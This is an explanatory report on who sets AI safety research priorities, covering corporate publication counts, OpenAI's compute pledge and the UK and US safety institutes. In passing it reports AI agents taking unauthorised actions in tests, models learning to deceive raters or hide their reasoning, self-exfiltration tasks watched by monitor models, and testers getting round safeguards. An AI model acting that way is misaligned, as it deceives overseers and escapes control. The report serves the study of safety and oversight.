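# How AI developers and governments set the priorities of AI safety research

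## Who decides which AI safety research gets done?

AI safety research aims to make artificial intelligence systems less likely to cause serious harm, or to measure how likely they are to cause it. Much of it happens inside frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train models at or near the highest level of capability. Public bodies (government organisations that make rules for AI, test models or fund research) account for another part. Nobody assigns the topics; they depend on who pays the researchers, who owns the computers, who can examine a model before its release and what the law requires. Companies control more of these factors than governments do.

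### What counts as safety research

The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from companies, governments, universities and civil society in 13 countries. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) limit the field to work on making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". Work on making models able to do more is called capability research. The two overlap in practice, since a model that follows instructions more faithfully is safer and also sells better.

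Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they rated highly. This method works up to a point. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science that over 100 experts helped to produce, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that a model trained too hard on approval can learn to flatter or deceive its raters.

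Interpretability means studying a model's internal workings rather than only its answers. A researcher might record the activity inside a model while it gives honest and dishonest answers, then look for a pattern that distinguishes the two. Detectors based on such patterns exist but are not yet reliable, because a large model has billions of adjustable numbers and none of them corresponds neatly to a behaviour.

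An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Britain's public testing body, evaluated AI agents in 122 cybersecurity test runs over four days in July 2026. Agents are models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The agents in these tests took 19 unauthorised actions, but AISI found no real-world harm as a result, eWeek reported in *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

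Safeguards prevent or limit harmful use. One example is filtering weapons-related material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Such filtering matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users can often remove other protections from these models, and the Singapore agenda rates data filtering as the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

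Developers can monitor a model after release for problems in actual use. They might scan conversations for signs of fraud and close the accounts involved, although users who split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps can avoid detection.

Societal resilience is how well everyone outside the developer, including hospitals, banks and ministries, copes when prevention fails. For instance, British government teams used frontier models to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector software and then patched them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026). The Singapore agenda first included a separate chapter on resilience in 2026, after a year of growing misuse and malfunctions had shown the limits of prevention.

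### Regulator, institute, funder

It is easy to speak of "the government" as one actor in all this. The word covers bodies with quite different powers.

Regulators make or enforce binding rules. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office has enforced the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can handle many different tasks, since 2 August 2026. All providers must document these models. Providers of the most advanced ones must also address risks of large-scale harm, including biological and chemical incidents, cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission Starts Enforcing AI Act Rules and New Transparency Requirements* (2026). The Office can demand information, obtain access to a model to test it, and order corrections. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever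 is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

A safety institute tests models and studies their risks, usually without power to block a release. When the UK government founded its institute, AISI, in 2023, it stated in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that AISI was not a regulator and would not be responsible for release decisions. AISI's job was to evaluate advanced models, do basic safety research that companies and universities were not doing, and help developers, officials and academics share information.

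AISI's legal position has not changed since. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in *Guardrails for Growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will get access to new models, or that anything will be done when its assessment differs from the company's. The committee wants ministers to decide how much risk the country should accept, AISI to supply the evidence, and a separate regulator to enforce the result. For now, developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, as the Society for Computers & Law noted in its summary, *House of Commons Select Committee Calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* (2026).

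Research funders decide which questions university laboratories can afford to study, though they cannot demand to see a model or stop a release. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) funds research in most of the sciences. In June 2026, the NSF and DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, described a joint programme on interpretability, AI control (tools that give verifiable evidence that a model stays within set bounds) and robustness against deliberate attack. They present the work as pre-competitive, meaning it is early enough that rival firms can share the results.

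### The four levers

Funding is the most familiar way to decide which safety research gets done. Developers pay their own research staff and choose what they work on, while governments choose which grants to fund and what their own institutes study. Private foundations also have some influence through the research they fund. In 2026, for example, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences invited proposals on why models learn goals that fail under pressure or in unfamiliar conditions. Oregon State University advertised the call to its researchers as the *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*.

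Developers also control the vast majority of the computing power. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and the *International AI Safety Report* estimates that this cost has grown roughly 3.5-fold a year since 2020. An outside scientist who doubts a result about such a model cannot simply train another one to check. Public money buys researchers some computing power. In summer 2026 the NSF launched a $100 million programme of regional AI infrastructure hubs, according to *NSF Unveils $1.5B in Science & Engineering Funding* (ExecutiveGov, 2026). But the hubs serve researchers, students and teachers in general, without giving priority to safety, and the programme's entire budget is less than the cost of one leading model.

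Researchers cannot simply buy access to unreleased models. The leading companies have systems in-house that are more capable than anything on sale, and a developer normally decides who else may examine them, although its home government can interfere. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. By mid-October AISI was again testing some of the latest models under its voluntary agreements, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express, 2026).

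Only governments can impose legal duties on developers. Legislatures create these duties and regulators enforce them. Besides the EU's AI Act, examples include California's SB 53, which requires developers to disclose their safety frameworks and report incidents, and South Korea's law on high-impact systems in critical sectors. Such laws seldom name a research project, but they still influence which research gets done. If a developer must assess whether its model could escape human control, for example, someone has to invent a test for that.

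### Why sincere people choose differently

Suppose a research project costs a company $10 million and prevents $30 million of harm, of which only $6 million would have fallen on the company. The project would be well worth funding for society, but the company would be spending $10 million to save itself $6 million.

If a project costs *C* and prevents harm *H*, society gains whenever *H* is greater than *C*. The company gains only when *s* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *s* is the share of the harm that would have fallen on the company. Here *s* is one fifth, so at a cost of 10 the company has no financial reason to fund a project that prevents less than 50 of harm. Projects that prevent between 10 and 50 are worth doing but lose the company money. Economists call the benefit that goes to others a spillover.

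Bengio, Clare and colleagues explain why so much of the harm would fall outside the company. Damage can be diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and the victims may not be customers. When someone uses an AI system to make fake intimate images, the harm to the person shown never appears in the developer's accounts. Liability law could in principle make the developer pay for such harm, and if courts raised the company's share from 6 to 12, the project would become profitable. It is unclear whether existing law can do this for AI, since responsibility is divided among developers, application builders and users.

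The company's decision is sensitive to circumstances, as three variations on the same project show.

| Invented case | Company's benefit | Company's cost | Net result for the company | Harm prevented overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project as described | 6 | 10 | −4 | 30 |
| The result also improves the product, adding 7 in profit | 13 | 10 | +3 | 30 |
| Two rivals copy the improvement, cutting that profit to 2 | 8 | 10 | −2 | 90 |
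| A rule requires the project, with a certain fine of 15 for skipping it | 21 | 10 | +11 | 30 |

The commercial value of some safety work explains a good deal about corporate research agendas. A company that funds safety work where it also helps sales can be sincere about safety and still invest heavily in making models follow instructions but little in, for example, screening orders for synthetic DNA.

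If two other companies copy the research, it is worth three times as much to the public, because three companies use it, but less to the company that paid for it. All three could gain by splitting the cost, since each would pay about 3.3 and avoid 6 of harm to itself. However, each would gain more by letting the other two pay. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues are fairly hopeful about cooperation. They describe "areas of mutual interest", such as risk thresholds and some verification methods, where a developer loses little competitive advantage by sharing, and they compare these with the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange.

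The rule works in the table because the fine is certain. If the regulator catches only one offender in five, the expected fine drops to 3, the company's benefit drops to 9, and the company again does better by skipping the project. A grant can achieve the same result without a threat. If a public funder had paid 5 of the original cost of 10, the company would have gained 1, and the public would have received protection worth 24 for 5.

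*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the spillover argument to safety research. Exploratory work is expensive at the outset and others can easily use the results, so the market probably supplies too little of it. The paper treats public grants as essential and adds a less conventional remedy, compulsory insurance for developers. Insurers pay for accidents, so they have a reason to fund prevention, and they could pool the research in a single organisation.

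Formal models support the argument with qualifications. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that run customer chatbots. The supplier first decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each agency over a fee, and each agency can add its own safety training before the agencies compete for customers. The supplier's training helps every agency, but the supplier keeps only part of the gain after bargaining, so it may invest too little. The agencies tend to invest more than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and wins it business from the others. Competition therefore does not always work against safety. Minimum safety rules raise investment in this model, though strict ones cut profits and might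 drive the supplier out of the market.

Tsoy covers lower-impact errors such as bad advice, not catastrophes. For catastrophes the gap is probably wider, because a company can't lose more than it owns. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) comes closer to that problem with a model in which each investor in AI takes the overall level of risk as given and ignores its own contribution. Depending on the model's assumptions, either a small coordinated cut in AI capacity leaves people better off or the market builds too little.

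A government's priorities can still differ from the public interest. Governments increasingly regard AI as a strategic industry, and a government that expects foreign rivals to skip a precaution may hesitate to impose it at home.

### What developers see first

In practice, nobody knows how much harm a project will prevent, as everyone did in the example, but the developer's guess is often the best informed. Its staff know what went into the training data, which problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. Much of this information stays inside the company. A public body that sets its agenda from published work is studying older models, and if it mistakenly requires a project that costs 10 and prevents only 4 of harm, the same fine will make the developer carry it out.

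Something like this has already happened with computing thresholds. Under several governance schemes, whether a model needs extra scrutiny depends on how much computing was used to train it. Developers have since found that they can also make a model more capable by letting it use more computing while it works out an answer, which a training threshold does not count. Major legislation usually takes years, while capabilities improve from month to month.

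Understaffing makes the delay worse. Lawfare reported in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) that the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for enforcement and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Other countries have similar problems. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, assessed 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) and found most of them better prepared in institutions and organisation than in technical safety and evaluation.

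Governments, however, know some things that developers don't. A developer can test whether its model gives correct answers about dangerous pathogens. But judging whether those answers would bring a real attacker closer to a weapon depends partly on what security services know about attackers and weapons, and they cannot share most of that with a company. The UK government gave this as one of its reasons for building its own testing body.

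## What safety research do AI companies pay for?

Frontier developers publish papers on their safety research but not itemized budgets for it. Several groups of researchers have sorted these papers by topic. The papers are a fair but incomplete guide to what the companies pay for, because they include only work the companies are willing to make public.

### What the companies publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) is an early review from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. A paper qualified if it appeared on a company's website or its first author worked there, and if it could help developers build systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. These criteria excluded some related work,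 such as methods for fixing a model after release or for removing private data from it.

Each paper went into a single category. Delaney and colleagues also judged whether each kind of research would make a company's products more useful.

| Research area | Papers | Share | Likely effect on the company's products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | 39% | Large, and quick for established methods |
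| Interpretability | 19 | 24% | Indirect, through a better understanding of models |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% | Opens up higher-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | May give hints on making models more capable |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 | 4% | Some remedies could make models less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% | Large, though some of the work is still very theoretical |
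| Safety by design (alternatives to today's training methods) | 2 | 3% | Unlikely in the near future |
| Unlearning of dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% | Little |
| Model organisms (simple models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | 1% | Little |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | 0% | Valuable as companies deploy more agents |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 | 0% | Little, except that it may permit deployment |

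The top four areas account for 69 of the 80 papers. Delaney and colleagues expected model organisms, interacting systems and safety by design to remain little studied without money from governments, universities or philanthropists. That forecast now looks too pessimistic for model organisms. By 2026, staff at all three companies were mentoring outside researchers on model organisms and control, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a grading of nine developers by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale AI risks.

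Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used a much broader definition of safety. They started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and picked out 1,178 on safety and reliability. Of these, 383 came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and 795 from six leading American universities. They used a language model to sort the papers by title and abstract into eight categories: alignment, testing and evaluation, interpretability, privacy and security, ethics and bias, agents, policy, and the risks of products in use.

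The companies' papers concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation. Few covered policy, agents or products in use, and research on bias came mostly from the universities. Safety made up a slightly larger share of generative AI research at the companies (16 percent) than at the universities (12 percent), after an adjustment for papers with authors from several institutions.

Strauss and colleagues also searched the whole collection for keywords on high-risk subjects, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. They found such keywords in only 4 percent of the companies' generative AI papers and 6 percent of the universities'. Six corporate papers dealt with behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion. No paper from either group covered addiction to AI products or the relationships people form with them.

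The most recent count is from the Future of Life Institute. It includes papers that could plausibly help avert large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI, but excludes work on capabilities and on hallucinations (false statements that models present as fact). From the start of 2023 to 31 May 2026, Anthropic published 46 such papers, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta 9 and Alibaba 4. The institute found none from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral.

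The nine companies together published 40 of these papers in 2024 and 41 in 2025, while their models improved a great deal. They published 24 in the first five months of 2026, so output may be growing again. The comparison is slightly unreliable, however, because the institute took over an existing list that ended in July 2025 and extended it with its own research.

*How much of AI labs research is safety* (Finke, 2026) measured safety research as a share of everything the companies publish. It used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic.

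The result for Anthropic is surprising because the Future of Life Institute counted 7 safety papers from the company in 2023 and 20 in 2025. Both findings could be right if Anthropic's other announcements grew even faster. But Finke probably also undercounted Anthropic's safety research, because the company publishes much of its alignment work on a separate blog that his program did not search.

### Why the counts are incomplete

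Outsiders can't calculate what share of a company's research is about safety, because they don't know how much research it does in total. As one commenter on Finke's analysis pointed out, developers rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. If a company kept all that research secret and published only three safety papers, safety would make up 100 percent of its published work. Google DeepMind's safety share looks smaller because it also publishes a lot of work in other sciences.

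Companies also leave some safety research unpublished. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons. A method for resisting attacks may be less effective once attackers have read about it, and a method that also improves the product may help competitors. Sometimes the researchers don't want to spend weeks writing a paper. Robustness research is especially likely to stay unpublished, so the 10 papers in the table may understate how much of it the companies do.

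Other work goes directly into products and internal systems. OpenAI, for example, uses an AI model to monitor its internal coding agents. The model reads each agent's full conversation, including its reasoning and tool use, and alerts staff to actions that may go against the user's intent or break company rules. Building and running such a system takes engineers and computing power every day, but the only publication about it might be one blog post. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their collection, although these are standard safeguards in chatbots.

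The line between safety research and other AI research is unclear. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as a safety technique and also made chatbots far more helpful. Strauss and colleagues count making a model "functional, helpful, and harmless" as alignment, so some of the papers they classify as safety research could just as well be product research. To test whether a model can do something dangerous, researchers often have to get the best performance they can from it, and in the process they may learn how to improve models in general.

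Finally, none of these counts can show where most of the money went, because papers take very different amounts of effort. Two people may write one in a month, while another requires a large team and an expensive training run.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

A promise of computing power would avoid some of these problems. OpenAI made one in July 2023, when it announced Superalignment, a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites the pledge as a forerunner of current proposals to reserve computing power for safety.

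Because of the words "to date", the team's share of OpenAI's computing power could shrink as the company acquired more. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units when it made the pledge, so that it owed the team 20. If the company later had 400 units, those 20 would be only 5 percent of the total. The wording also left unclear whether the team could use all 20 units throughout the four years or would get a fixed amount of computing to spread across them, which would be far less generous.

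The team did produce research. In one project, it had GPT-4 write explanations of what individual neurons do in GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, to test whether AI could help with interpretability.

In May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that his group had at times struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share and had repeatedly turned down requests for processors. Delaney and colleagues noted that Leike moved to Anthropic to continue working on AI-assisted safety research. OpenAI continued to do safety research after disbanding the team, publishing 9 of the papers on the Future of Life Institute's list in 2025 and another 5 by the end of May 2026.

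### What companies disclose now

The public still cannot tell whether a given developer spends 1 percent or 20 percent of its computing power on safety. The Future of Life Institute grades companies on 37 indicators, but none measures the size of the safety staff, the safety budget or safety's share of computing power. The closest substitutes are the number of papers a company publishes and the support it gives outside researchers.

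Financial accounts give only a partial view of spending on safety research. Gan reports that at least 73 percent of one frontier developer's spending on computing power in its 2026 accounts went to something other than serving paying customers, but that figure combines safety research with the far larger effort to build new models. In a securities filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. That description does not show how much goes to safety either.

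Gan's economic model assumes a starting split of 5 percent of computing power for safety research, 50 percent for capability research and 45 percent for serving customers. He bases these numbers on a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and no company has confirmed them. Even an honest company might find its safety share hard to calculate. A cloud provider can see whether a job is training a model or answering customers, but telling whether an experiment is for safety or capability is much harder.

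Companies also publish safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. On loss of control, the companies typically described open research directions instead of protective measures. The frameworks therefore show what a company thinks it still has to invent, but not how many people are working on it.

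The companies are more specific about the money they give away. OpenAI has a $2 million grant programme for independent research on AI and mental health, which drew more than 1,000 applications. In February 2026 it also committed $7.5 million to a British government fund for alignment research. The Future of Life Institute lists a Google DeepMind fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year, although this figure comes from a third-party website. Anthropic pays for four-month research fellowships. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offer outside researchers free use of their models, usually worth up to about $1,000 per project. The institute found no grant programme for outside safety research at the other six companies.

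These sums are small compared with the cost of a single leading model. But in March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit attached to the company, committed to investing at least $1 billion within 12 months, the first part of a $25 billion programme. The programme covers curing diseases as well as "AI resilience", which includes industry standards and independent testing along with basic safety research. The announcement does not show how much will go to each.

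The gaps show little sign of closing. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, companies became less transparent about their large general-purpose models in 2025, after improving the year before.

### Do companies favour research that helps sell products?

Critics of the companies, such as Strauss and colleagues, argue that commercial incentives increasingly shape corporate research. They say developers have good reason not to study, or at least not to publish, problems that could put off customers or attract regulators. This would follow from the spillover argument.

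The large share of work on human feedback in Delaney and colleagues' table supports the critics, as does one comparison in Strauss and colleagues' keyword search. Companies published 24 papers on accuracy, which covers hallucinations and coding errors, and universities published 28, but on misinformation the counts were 8 and 53. Customers notice when a chatbot invents a court case, whereas most victims of a misinformation campaign never bought anything from the developer. These counts are small and depend on the choice of keywords.

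Some safety research could reduce sales. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) examines addiction to AI assistants and deskilling, in which people lose abilities because they leave too much to AI. One remedy it suggests is for assistants to encourage people to use them less. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the technical documentation of seven American and Chinese model families from 2022 to 2025 and found that developers gave these problems far less attention than hate speech, illegal content, cyberattacks or factual errors.

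Yet academic researchers neglected the same problems. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that, of about 18,000 articles at leading AI conferences in 2025, 10 were on cognitive and mental health and none were on deskilling. Commercial incentives are one of five explanations they offer, based largely on their own perception. Companies may also concentrate on what the law already requires, on harms that are easy to recognise in a single answer, or on problems where quick progress is likely. The fifth explanation is that academics follow the industry's lead. If so, companies could still be partly responsible for the neglect in academia.

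In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) found a similar pattern across 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Eleven percent of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of the AI ethics papers. Part of this gap exists because Silva assigned each paper to one field and defined ethics as the study of harms to people and groups. Still, the narrow focus is not limited to companies.

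Fear of liability may distort research as much as the hope of sales does. Delaney and colleagues suggest that a company might avoid building model organisms because evidence that it knew how its products could fail might make a court more likely to find it negligent. But lawsuits can also encourage research. OpenAI now tests new models for emotional reliance and for how they handle self-harm over long conversations. It introduced these tests while families were bringing a growing number of wrongful-death cases against AI companies. The timing is consistent with the lawsuits having caused the change, but doesn't prove that they did.

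Other evidence fits the commercial explanation badly. Interpretability was the second-largest category in 2024, although its benefits to products were indirect and uncertain. Delaney and colleagues thought this might reflect Anthropic's values and history, since Anthropic wrote 12 of the papers. Honesty research produced only three papers, even though it would make products much more reliable. Companies may have kept some of that work secret because it was valuable, so the commercial explanation is hard to test with publications alone.

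If safety research were mainly a way to sell products, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral would presumably have published some of it. Strauss and colleagues also give a non-commercial reason for the companies' priorities: a long-standing concern in parts of the field with unlikely but catastrophic events. They regard this concern as a distraction from present harms.

Developers can reasonably reply to the charge of bias that safety research only protects people if someone uses it, and that companies are more likely to use a method that also improves the product. Human feedback training spread through the industry for this reason. A developer that publishes its results also lets competitors adopt them for free. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it was sharing unfinished safety research faster through a new alignment blog, and that it was releasing its tests of whether people can monitor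 a model's reasoning.

Some of what OpenAI publishes reflects badly on it. In May 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally scored the written reasoning of some released models during training. OpenAI and other developers advise against this because a model trained this way may learn to hide what it is doing. The company said it had corrected the problem and had found no clear evidence of damage.

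The reply is less convincing for safety measures that make a product worse. Stanford HAI reports that making a model safer can make it less accurate, and that developers have no agreed way to decide between the two. For example, limiting a model's ability to pursue goals on its own could make it safer, but customers pay for agents with that ability. A developer that adopts such a measure loses sales, and publishing the method does not win those customers back.

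## What safety research do governments fund or carry out?

Governments have no AI products to sell, so they can pay for research whose results might drive away a developer's customers. The amount they do varies widely. Britain runs a large research institute that has no legal powers, and the United States runs a much smaller one. The European Union and China rely more on rules that require companies to do the testing.

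### The United Kingdom

UK AISI has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The 2025 Spending Review, in which the Treasury set departments' budgets for several years, included £240 million for the institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, almost twice the institute's current annual budget. The money is for testing new AI systems, research on their capabilities and risks, and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

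AISI began as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In July 2026 the government said AISI would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported.

UK AISI published its research agenda on 6 May 2025, according to the trade association techUK (2025). The institute prioritises risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and risks that the most advanced models make worse. It also looks for solutions that are "best delivered by a government backed research organisation". *Our Research Agenda* names six risk areas.

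| Risk area | What AISI studies |
|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | AI that helps people attack computer systems |
| Dual-use science | Scientific abilities that are useful but also open to misuse |
| Criminal misuse | AI that helps people commit other crimes |
| Autonomous systems | AI that takes harmful action without meaningful human oversight |
| Societal resilience | Risks that emerge as AI spreads through the economy and society |
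| Human influence | AI that manipulates, persuades or deceives people |

AISI withholds the details of its dual-use science research but describes some of its other methods. For cyber misuse, it had built more than 80 automated tests by the time it wrote the agenda. These are quick to run before a release but often miss what a skilled attacker could get a model to do, so AISI also has teams of cyber and AI specialists try to draw out a model's full abilities and measure how little human help it needs. It planned to compare amateurs who have an AI model with amateurs who have only the internet. The difference between the two groups' results, called uplift, shows how much the model adds to what people could already do.

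To study criminal misuse, AISI and other government bodies wrote requests for help with crimes, such as embezzling from a company without the auditors noticing. AISI reworded the requests in many ways, sent them to a range of models and had another language model grade each answer as substantial, insubstantial or a refusal. The tests measured only whether a model complied, not whether its advice would have worked. They also covered only text and single messages.

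The autonomous systems team built 50 tasks that test the abilities a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In one, the model does a legitimate job while trying to smuggle out a model's trained parameters, and a second AI watches for signs of theft.

AISI also works on remedies. One team studies how to control models that may be misaligned. This work filled a gap, because Delaney and colleagues had found no company papers on the subject.

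UK AISI's alignment team assumes that no known technique is reliable for AI beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI as capable as people across most intellectual work. According to UK AISI, the team sketches safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, and looks for gaps in them. It then tries to turn each gap into a well-defined problem that specialists in an existing field, such as theoretical computer science, could work on without first becoming experts in AI safety.

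Some of the money goes to outside researchers. In March 2025 the UK government launched a £5 million Challenge Fund, which offers academics and nonprofits up to £200,000 each. AISI also helps pay for a larger international fund, the Alignment Project. A separate Laboratory for AI Security Research, which assesses AI's impact on national security, started in 2024 with £8 million, according to Civil Service World's *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research*.

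In its annual report for 2025 to 2026, DSIT said that AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models and produced its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI also maintains Inspect, free evaluation software that researchers in other countries use.

None of this lets AISI stop a release. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords complained that Anthropic had launched two models, Fable 5 and Mythos, even though AISI had already found ways around their safeguards. The peer said some of the weaknesses could have let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and wanted a law allowing AISI to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models before launch, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

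### From safety to security

In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) to reflect a focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The government also created a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office. But the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change".

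Kyle was mostly right. The agenda that AISI published three months later still covered manipulation, loss of control and the effects of AI on society, which go well beyond security in the usual sense. But researchers who study bias lost a possible sponsor.

### The United States

The US AI center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. NIST set it up as the US AI Safety Institute after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and the center has had three names in three years. Its agreements with developers are voluntary.

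The institute showed signs of changing direction before its name changed. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent the institute's outside partners a new cooperation agreement. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of partner scientists, and it asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. CAISI would also examine foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Its main job was still to test models and write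 voluntary guidance. FedScoop reported in *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* that the center's primary role seemed "more or less the same".

In late September 2026, President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). As a result, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

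This time the mandate hardly changed. The text on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is almost the same as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". For now, the order defines super intelligence as the same technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The wording is confusing because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities.

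In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five priorities for the center: the spread of AI through the US economy, foreign adoption of American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries. The list did not include alignment or loss of control, each of which has its own team at AISI.

### The AI Action Plan and other federal research

Alignment and control do appear in broader federal plans. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, which DARPA would lead with CAISI and the NSF. The joint programme that the NSF and DARPA described in June 2026 covers the same three subjects. The Action Plan also called for better ways to measure what AI systems can do, places to test them, and evaluations of frontier models for national security risks.

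The plan sought to advance the science of measurement through a NIST consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations. NIST then removed "safety" from the consortium's name and gave it six task groups, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. One group covers chemical and biological security and another covers bias in generative tools, so bias remains part of the consortium's work despite the dispute over vocabulary. FedScoop could not establish what the consortium had achieved by then because NIST had not published records of its meetings or results.

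The plan's recommendation on AI incidents has produced more visible results. In May 2026, NIST brought together more than 400 people from government, industry and academia to discuss such incidents (NIST, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants warned that automated attacks and failing agents might move faster than the people trying to stop them.

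In October the center and two federal security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents break out of their limits during training or testing. The practices include shutting down the behaviour, confirming that the agent is contained before it resumes work and notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The guidance addresses loss of control without using the term, although the center's March priorities left the subject out.

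Other federal money supports university research. In 2023 the NSF, in partnership with the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, awarded $10.9 million for research on the safety of machine learning systems. Congress is also considering a permanent National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers and students the computing power and data they need to study AI outside AI companies. Like the NSF's infrastructure hubs, it would serve many fields.

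### Ten million dollars or a hundred?

For fiscal year 2026, Congress gave the center up to $10 million. That is about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill that would establish the center in law. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, still less than a quarter of what AISI gets. The sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, called that figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment proposing $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the center would need, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's limit on the number of technical experts the center could hire. An authorisation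 only sets what Congress may spend, so the center would still depend on yearly appropriations.

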